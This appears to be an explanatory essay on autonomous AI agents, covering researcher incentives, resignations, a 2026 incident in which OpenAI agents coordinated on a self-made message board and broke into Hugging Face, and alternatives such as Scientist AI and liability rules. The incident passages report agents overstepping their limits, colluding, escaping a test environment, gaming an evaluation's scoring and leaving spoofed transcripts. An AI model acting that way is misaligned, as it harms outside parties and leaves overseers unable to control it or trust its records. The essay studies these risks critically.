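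Some researchers hope that agents will do safety research. If machines improve faster than people can study them, people may need machines to keep up. In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team at OpenAI whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.) OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded it the following May after both leaders resigned.

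Bengio considers it absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors, according to the introduction to the podcast interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. His objection is strongest where nobody can easily check the result. Proof-checking software will reject a faulty proof, but a faulty safety plan may look fine until the system it was meant to control is running. Models have so far been weak at research that needs judgment, as METR found when it had them design tests. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

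The hope that agents will help safety research keep up depends on their being at least as good at safety research as at the rest of AI research, and the evidence so far suggests they are worse at it. As an invented example, suppose agents double the speed of research that makes models more capable but make safety research only 50% faster. After a year, capability research would have made two years' progress at the old rate and safety research a year and a half, so safety would have fallen six months behind.

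The remaining justification is that present agents are weak enough to learn from. When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it said it was probably better to introduce the ability while its models still needed only modest safeguards, so it could start dealing with any problems "before the stakes are too high". The alternative was to wait and introduce it in a much more dangerous model. Only this one of the four justifications is specifically about agents, and I think most engineers would recognise it as good practice.

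 It works only if a company notices the problems and is willing to stop for them.

### Jobs, equity and who leaves

People seldom list salary or prestige among their reasons for building something dangerous, though both may affect which reasons they find convincing. Brockman and Sutskever published their account of AGI's risks on the day OpenAI announced a new legal structure for raising capital, and they ended the discussion with "we're hiring!" Brockman added that he could imagine no more important problem to work on. A warning can therefore help a company recruit, because someone who believes that AGI could ruin the world, and that good people could prevent this, has a reason to join a company that is building it.

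Bengio describes how enjoyment and reputation affected him. He says in his October letter that he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, so he believed what he "needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find solutions in time, until ChatGPT changed his mind.

Equity gives employees a more measurable reason to stay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that price, a 0.001 per cent stake is worth $15 million.

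OpenAI used equity to discourage criticism. Until 2024, its exit agreements let it cancel the vested shares of former employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped this condition after Vox reported on it.

Coxon also described a kind of fatalism among his colleagues. He said in a TIME interview, which Bengio quotes, that people accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. If so, the belief that others will build agents anyway motivates founders and also lets employees who dislike the race carry on without having to defend it.

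When people leave a company over safety, those who remain are on average more comfortable with the work. Some who left have also started competitors. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Leike went to Anthropic that year, after writing that safety at OpenAI had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

These accounts come from a few people, most of whom spoke after leaving. They show that money, reputation and resignation to the race can influence researchers, but not how many would have chosen differently without those pressures. Coxon gave up his shares, and many people without a large stake presumably stay because they believe in the work.

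### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). OpenAI did not know that its agents were carrying out the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

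OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board one agent had created. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy. When the board's creator was running out of computing budget, it passed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to others. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

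Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers. This is close to what Soares had predicted about training for long tasks. The agents kept working towards a good result on the test long after a sensible person would have asked whether the test was worth the effort.

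Fortune notes that OpenAI asked the investigation team to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, from noze, adds that METR worked without payment and that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. This is a problem for anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading their records, since some of the records may be false.

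The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the investigators used the same phrase in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last warning people get. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had already seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

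Some employees had noticed the danger before the attack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two of them had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen the messages, but it was the employees who said that no new safeguards followed.

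This is bad evidence that present agents are correctable. The immediate damage was limited, as Booth says, and OpenAI investigated and made changes, so the agents were correctable in the sense that people could eventually stop them. But the company had seen the problem about two months earlier and kept going. Whether anyone corrects an agent depends partly on the release schedule, and a more capable agent might do far more harm in two months.

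*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, argues that the public was wrong to see the break-in as evidence of rogue AI. It says people usually fear a machine that has general intelligence but follows an instruction so literally that it never notices when the result becomes absurd. These traits can't go together, Archer and Suhendra argue, because a generally intelligent agent would step back and ask what the instruction was for. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story from the inside and can't question whether it still makes sense. On this view, a model that seems to rebel has reached the limit of its generality.

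Archer and Suhendra's description fits METR's finding quite well, since the agents were trying to pass a test, not acting on a grievance. Their argument about general intelligence is weaker. People can reflect on a plan, understand why others object to it, and carry on because they want the result, so the ability to reflect doesn't guarantee good aims. And if they are right that current models can't question a plan, developers have more reason to be careful about giving those models the means to carry one out. They accept that the systems pose risks. Bengio attributes the misbehaviour to the way companies train agents, and he likewise says that words such as "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and don't excuse the developers.

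### Resignations and promises

Coxon's resignation turned an argument among specialists into a public one. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

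Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he also judged current models to be low-risk. The two judgements are consistent, because his 10 per cent estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. The low risk of present agents is a reason to release this year's model, but it has no bearing on whether a company should use that model to help build the next one, and so on until the risk is no longer low.

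Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a calculation, and he stayed in his job because he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Joe Benton, by contrast, had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. Benton, who was about to join METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

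On 8 October Bengio asked others to follow. He acknowledged that staff at the leading companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, and said he wasn't judging those who stayed. But he thought their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he was recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

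The risk of leaving, as Bengio advises, is that the companies would carry on with fewer people who object. Two employees warned OpenAI's executives before July, which might not have happened if everyone like them had already left, but the warning was ignored. Bengio's advice is sound if enough people leave to slow a company down or make outside oversight work, but it could make things worse if only a few of the most worried go.

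Heads of the companies were by then calling for a slowdown themselves. Bengio said in September that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). By his account, Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. He compared the situation to 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control and the plan failed because neither side would leave the race first.

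OpenAI did make some changes. On 18 August it said it was slowing the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It had let outsiders examine its agents' records, and in late September it scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face hack foreseeable.

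But the companies kept releasing agents. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe concerns that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misbehaviour, but OpenAI had released it anyway by mid-September. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were both available by November. By 18 November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. The next day, Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised that way.

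The American government's main response was voluntary. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before the standards exist. An auditor might have made OpenAI take its own warnings from May more seriously. But an audit of a company's controls covers only how carefully the company builds agents, not whether it should build them.

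## Proposals to build capable AI without autonomous agents

People who think companies shouldn't build autonomous agents have proposed alternatives. Some are designs for a different kind of AI system, and others limit how much current systems may do on their own.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019 while working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He thought that people who feared AI had been picturing a single machine that could do everything and had plans of its own, whereas industry develops software one task at a time. He expected this approach to continue until there was a service for practically every task, including developing new services, and called the result Comprehensive AI Services.

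A service does a bounded job with limited time and computing, then stops. For the trip to Lisbon, one service would list flights, another would guess which hotels the traveller would like, and another would check the total against the $2,000 limit. The traveller, or a simple program, would pass the results from one service to the next. Developers wouldn't train any of the services to get the traveller to Lisbon.

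Drexler also pointed out that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. A translation program needs some knowledge of law, cooking and football to translate texts about them, but it only translates. GPT-3 was later evidence for this. He also argued that AI could speed up AI research without any program rewriting itself, if AI services carried out the steps of the research while people chose what to build.

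Without agents, customers would give up the convenience of handing over a whole job, and developers would give up whatever a system learns by doing one from start to finish. Tobin found that the second loss was serious when his start-up's chains of fixed steps kept breaking. Drexler's forecast has held up better in science, where AlphaFold does a single task, predicting protein structures, extremely well.

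Drexler expected that several very capable systems could check one another without colluding, as long as they differed in training and purpose and shared no memory. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 met few of those conditions. They had the same test to pass, and one set up a message board. The break-in therefore doesn't refute Drexler, but it suggests that keeping the systems separate takes constant work.

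### Bengio's diagnosis

Yoshua Bengio's alternative starts from an account of how present systems come to pursue goals. In his September 2026 post, he argued that imitation and reinforcement learning both contribute. By imitating human writing, a model absorbs goals such as survival and control over its circumstances. Reinforcement learning can lead to the same goals, because staying switched on, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful for almost any task. A system that searches well for rewarded actions will therefore tend to develop these goals, even though nobody asked for them.

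He explains coordination between agents in the same way. When their goals overlap, communicating helps each of them. Models search better as they get larger and train for longer, so he expects this kind of misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train them.

Bengio calls these hypotheses, and the two causes are hard to tell apart. AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement alone and showed no self-preserving behavior, but a program that can only choose Go moves has no way to show any. Separating the causes would take two otherwise equal models, one of them trained without any text about wanting to survive. Bengio's practical conclusion doesn't depend on which cause is responsible. If either stage can produce unwanted goals, a cautious developer would want to replace both.

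### How a Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacing agents with Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part of the system proposes theories to explain the data, and another uses them to give probabilities for answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) worked out the mathematics and called the two parts the Explainer and the Predictor.

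To build a Scientist AI, developers would first relabel the training text. An ordinary language model trained on an old advertisement saying "smoking is harmless" learns to write similar claims. The relabeling software would instead record that a certain company made this claim in a certain year, and would treat the claim itself as a separate statement that may be true or false. Only information such as direct measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs would count as fact. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "Red is the best color", which would likewise become a record of what somebody said.

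Developers would then train the Predictor so that

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

where Q is its answer and P is the probability that statement y is true, given the context x and a fixed collection of data D. In LawZero's example, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A language model's probabilities concern which words come next, which is a different question.

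For harder questions, the Explainer generates other statements that might matter, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities as well. Suppose the question is whether a hotel in Lisbon will close next year, and the Explainer generates the statement that the owner is bankrupt. If the Predictor estimates a 20 per cent chance of bankruptcy, and a 70 per cent chance of closure if the owner is bankrupt and 5 per cent otherwise, the answer is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18 per cent. A reader who knows the owner can dispute the 20 per cent estimate.

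The most important safety rule is "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answer. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. A Predictor that learns only from data collected beforehand gets no reward for making its predictions come true in this way. Developers also must not choose between versions based on what happened after release, although they may add later observations to the data for a new training run.

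A business would find that last restriction hard to keep. If a firm sold several versions and kept whichever one customers renewed, it would be selecting for the effect on customers. Chatbots learned to flatter users through this kind of selection.

A Scientist AI would replace agents mainly in research and forecasting. It would not chat or, by itself, make bookings. In response to Gwern's claim that a system must choose its own experiments to learn quickly, Bengio and Cohen's group argues that ordinary calculation can turn predictions into experimental designs without a trained agent. For example, if a glue fails at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, a program can use the AI's estimates of how likely the glue is to hold at each temperature to pick the test whose result is hardest to predict. It would pick 500 degrees, where a test yields one bit of information, over 100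 degrees, where a test yields only 0.47.

### Checking other systems

The Predictor can also judge whether an answer or action is too dangerous. Its designers name a harmful event H, and the surrounding software calculates

increase = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

where logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the software prints "noprediction" instead of the answer.

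In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the recipe works and a 30 per cent chance that saying so will lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, the increase would be about 3.7. With a threshold of, say, 0.1, the system would withhold the answer.

The same check could be applied to an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an outside scaffold holds the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates the benefits and harms of each important action before it goes ahead. For example, an AI travel agent would consult the Predictor before making a purchase. *AI Safety* treats this as one layer of protection and also recommends independent verification and operational controls.

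Bengio and Richardson's group acknowledges that when steps are checked one at a time, many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an agent takes 50 steps that each add 0.09 to the log-odds of harm. If the effects accumulate, the odds of harm rise 90-fold, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 8 per cent. Designers could limit the total risk for the whole job, but they would have to work out how the risks combine.

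A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would replace the human who approves an agent's actions, but not the agent itself. This is probably its best commercial prospect, since human approval is slow and expensive. The guardrail could also make agents easier to sell. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is researching agentic extensions of the design, so even the best-known group working on non-agentic AI expects people to want agents.

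### The safety proof

The 2026 paper proves that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof groups together randomly initialised Predictors that are about equally far from the honest answers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor after training would be at most one in a million. The argument depends on both numbers being small, but neither can be computed directly in practice.

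Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot and would cause such harm only by misjudging 100 dangerous turns with each of 100 users. If 1 Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But correlated errors are the main reason to doubt that R is small. If a Predictor wrongly learned from thin evidence that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, it would make the same mistake with every user, so one misconception could produce all 10,000 errors. They concede something similar in the paper's appendix, where they say that the argument can fail if the harmful errors barely affect the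 training score.

The authors propose testing the claim about R by training many Predictors, grouping them by error and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents that use the Predictor. Even an honest Predictor may miss a hazard if the data contain too little information to reveal it.

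### What LawZero has built, and with what money

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). The donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky about oracles in 2011, and Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky used to run. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that August, and LawZero (2026) reported a donation of computing from the chip-maker NVIDIA the following July.

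Much larger funding then came from governments. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September the two countries committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more scientists and a large computing facility, partly in Canada, and that LawZero plans an office in Berlin.

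This commitment is large for a research group but very small by the standards of the companies that build agents. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Even if a Canadian dollar were worth an American one, the whole commitment would equal less than two days of that revenue, and Anthropic's share offering raised at least 270 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because Anthropic also has to serve its customers. But LawZero also needs large-scale computing to show that its method can compete.

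So far its results are mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the software that relabels the training text but gives no finished method and leaves the main experiments to future work. LawZero's *Research* includes one set of experiments on existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, by switching parts of it off or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch parts of a network off during training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. The result is a useful warning about current systems, but not evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

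### Limiting agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, would prohibit much less. It divides systems into five levels according to what the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
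| Tool call | How to run a function | Which functions to run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and her colleagues object to the last level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed product announcements, news reports and earlier research, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. For example, a stranger who hijacks an agent may get it to send out confidential information, then use that information to find more victims. They favour semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

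Mitchell and her co-authors base their case on a survey of arguments and incidents, which can't show how quickly the risk grows from one level of autonomy to the next. Their definition is also hard to apply to coding agents, which write and run new code all day, because whether these agents count as fully autonomous depends on whether the constraints around them hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors had worked when they wrote the paper.

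Unger and Narayanan's October 2026 programme would change agents so that people can see the steps in their work and take part in them. It does not aim to stop automation, which they think is sometimes clearly good. They compare today's models to one trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, which could produce another in the same style but could not take anyone through the sketches and revisions. Companies such as Mercor already collect the records of people's work that a more open agent would need, and Meta records its own employees, mostly to automate more jobs.

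Unger and Narayanan point out that the same recordings could train agents that work with people. But a firm that has bought the recordings could also use them to replace workers, which may pay sooner. Unger and Narayanan respond that a small but growing number of businesses have come to favor collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation. They describe the research directions as tentative, so there is no product to judge yet. Visible steps are also useful only if they are genuine, and the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were spoofed.

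The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre want society to build AI tools instead of AGI. They co-founded the Future of Life Institute, another of LawZero's donors. Tegmark argues that most of what people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines and safer roads, doesn't require AGI. He wants governments to make AI companies show that a product is safe before selling it, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. Controllable tools could pass such a test, but he doubts that AGI currently could.

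*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely capable, but it works on one subject and takes no actions. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre would restrict systems that are strong in all three and be much more permissive about those that are weak in at least one. This would rule out less than a ban on agents, since it would allow an agent that only books hotels. The difficult case is a very capable general chatbot, which is passive when the company releases it but becomes an agent when a customer runs it in a loop that carries out its instructions.

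### Wrapping, planning and the market

Any useful predictor can be turned into an agent in the same way. Bengio and Cohen's group conceded in 2025 that somebody could ask a Scientist AI how to reach a goal, act on the answer, report the result and ask again. The Predictor is in effect the function f from Karnofsky's 2011 program, which was just as easy to turn into an agent. The group says the guardrail, security around the system and the law would all be needed to prevent people from using a Scientist AI this way.

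Even when people wrap it, a Predictor that works as intended would protect a careful user from being manipulated, because it gives the same probability whatever the reader plans to do with it. An agent pursuing a certain outcome, by contrast, will choose its words according to how the reader is likely to react. With a Predictor, the only goal would be in the wrapper, where an auditor can read it. The design would not stop the fool Wilson worried about in 2005, who has a bad goal of his own and removes the guardrail.

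Yudkowsky had earlier objected that a machine needs goals even to decide what to think about. Bengio and his colleagues reply that the Explainer can search for statements that account for the data, and that explicit code can handle any other choices, such as which tool to use. Looking for a good explanation is a kind of goal, but changing the world doesn't help achieve it.

The Scientist AI proposal is more convincing for answering questions than for carrying out long projects, which require a person or system to propose good plans and revise them when they fail. Current models became much better at this through reinforcement learning on long tasks, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid. If a developer uses an ordinary language model to propose the plans, that model's bad tendencies will affect them, and the Predictor has to catch the resulting problems. Nobody has yet shown that a system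 can plan as well without reinforcement learning on long tasks.

The most common reply is that tools will lose to agents in the market. Gwern said so in 2016, and an OpenAI employee known as roon said it again in July 2026. OpenAI sells agents, but many people who hope he is wrong agree with him.

Drexler argued that customers mostly want particular jobs done, and that bounded services can do them. Bengio and Cohen's group accepts that competition favours agents and says that only global coordination can solve the problem. The group hopes that countries will agree on rules more easily if they can get most of the benefits safely. Byrnes argued in 2019 that a rogue employee could turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one by deleting the code that makes it ask permission, whereas converting an oracle should take more work. He wasn't sure how much more. For language models it seems to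 be very little, since a few lines of code turned GPT-4 into the agent Auto-GPT.

### Whether the alternatives had a fair trial

Passive tools succeeded as products. ChatGPT and Deep Research both became popular when they could only answer questions or write reports, and companies still use chatbots more widely than agents. Companies added agents alongside these tools because agents could do jobs that the tools couldn't.

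Capable systems designed to stay passive have barely been tested against agents. LawZero started in 2025, months after OpenAI released Operator, and large government funding came more than a year later. No company has spent billions of dollars training a model the way Bengio proposes, so nobody can yet compare one with agents. Such a model might well do worse, since relabelling a large fraction of all digitised text would be a huge job and the result would be less pleasant to talk to.

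Drexler's proposal for AI services has been partly tested. Companies tried building assistants out of separate steps, and many switched to end-to-end training because it worked better. This was a reasonably fair test of which method completes more tasks, but it didn't test which is safer, and no buyer was paying for greater safety.

### Rules and liability

Liability could give companies a financial reason to have people review an agent's work, by making them pay for the harm its mistakes do to others. If a mistake costs the agent's owner $50 in refunds and a stranded family $2,000, a $30 check by a reviewer who catches half the errors saves the owner at most $25 per job on average, so it is never worth buying. If the owner must also compensate the family, each mistake costs the owner $2,050, and the check is worth buying when more than about 3 per cent of jobs go wrong. The owner could still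 use the agent, but would have reason to keep the reviewer until the error rate fell below that level.

Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Weaker or narrower systems would face lighter rules, so a company could lower its legal risk by building a tool. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive is a smaller step in this direction. It treats software as a product, and makers can owe compensation for a defect even if they weren't careless. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a family that only loses money on a hotel would probably have to rely on other laws.

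Compensation also fails when the harm is too large. Even a company worth $1.5 trillion can't pay for a catastrophe that kills millions, and there may be nobody left to sue after the kind Tallinn feared. For those risks, governments would need rules that apply before anyone builds or releases a system, such as Tegmark's safety standards or a limit on the computing power developers may use.

Such rules need a line that inspectors can check, and Byrnes thought "only pixels on a screen" was one. A commenter replied that a company about to cross any such line would insist that its upgrade was still narrow AI, particularly if a competitor would gain from the delay. Another commenter suggested controlling access to computer chips, because few factories make them and large computing centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. That would let a government limit how much AI a company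 can train, but the same chips can run a chatbot or an agent, so inspectors would still have to check what the software is allowed to do.
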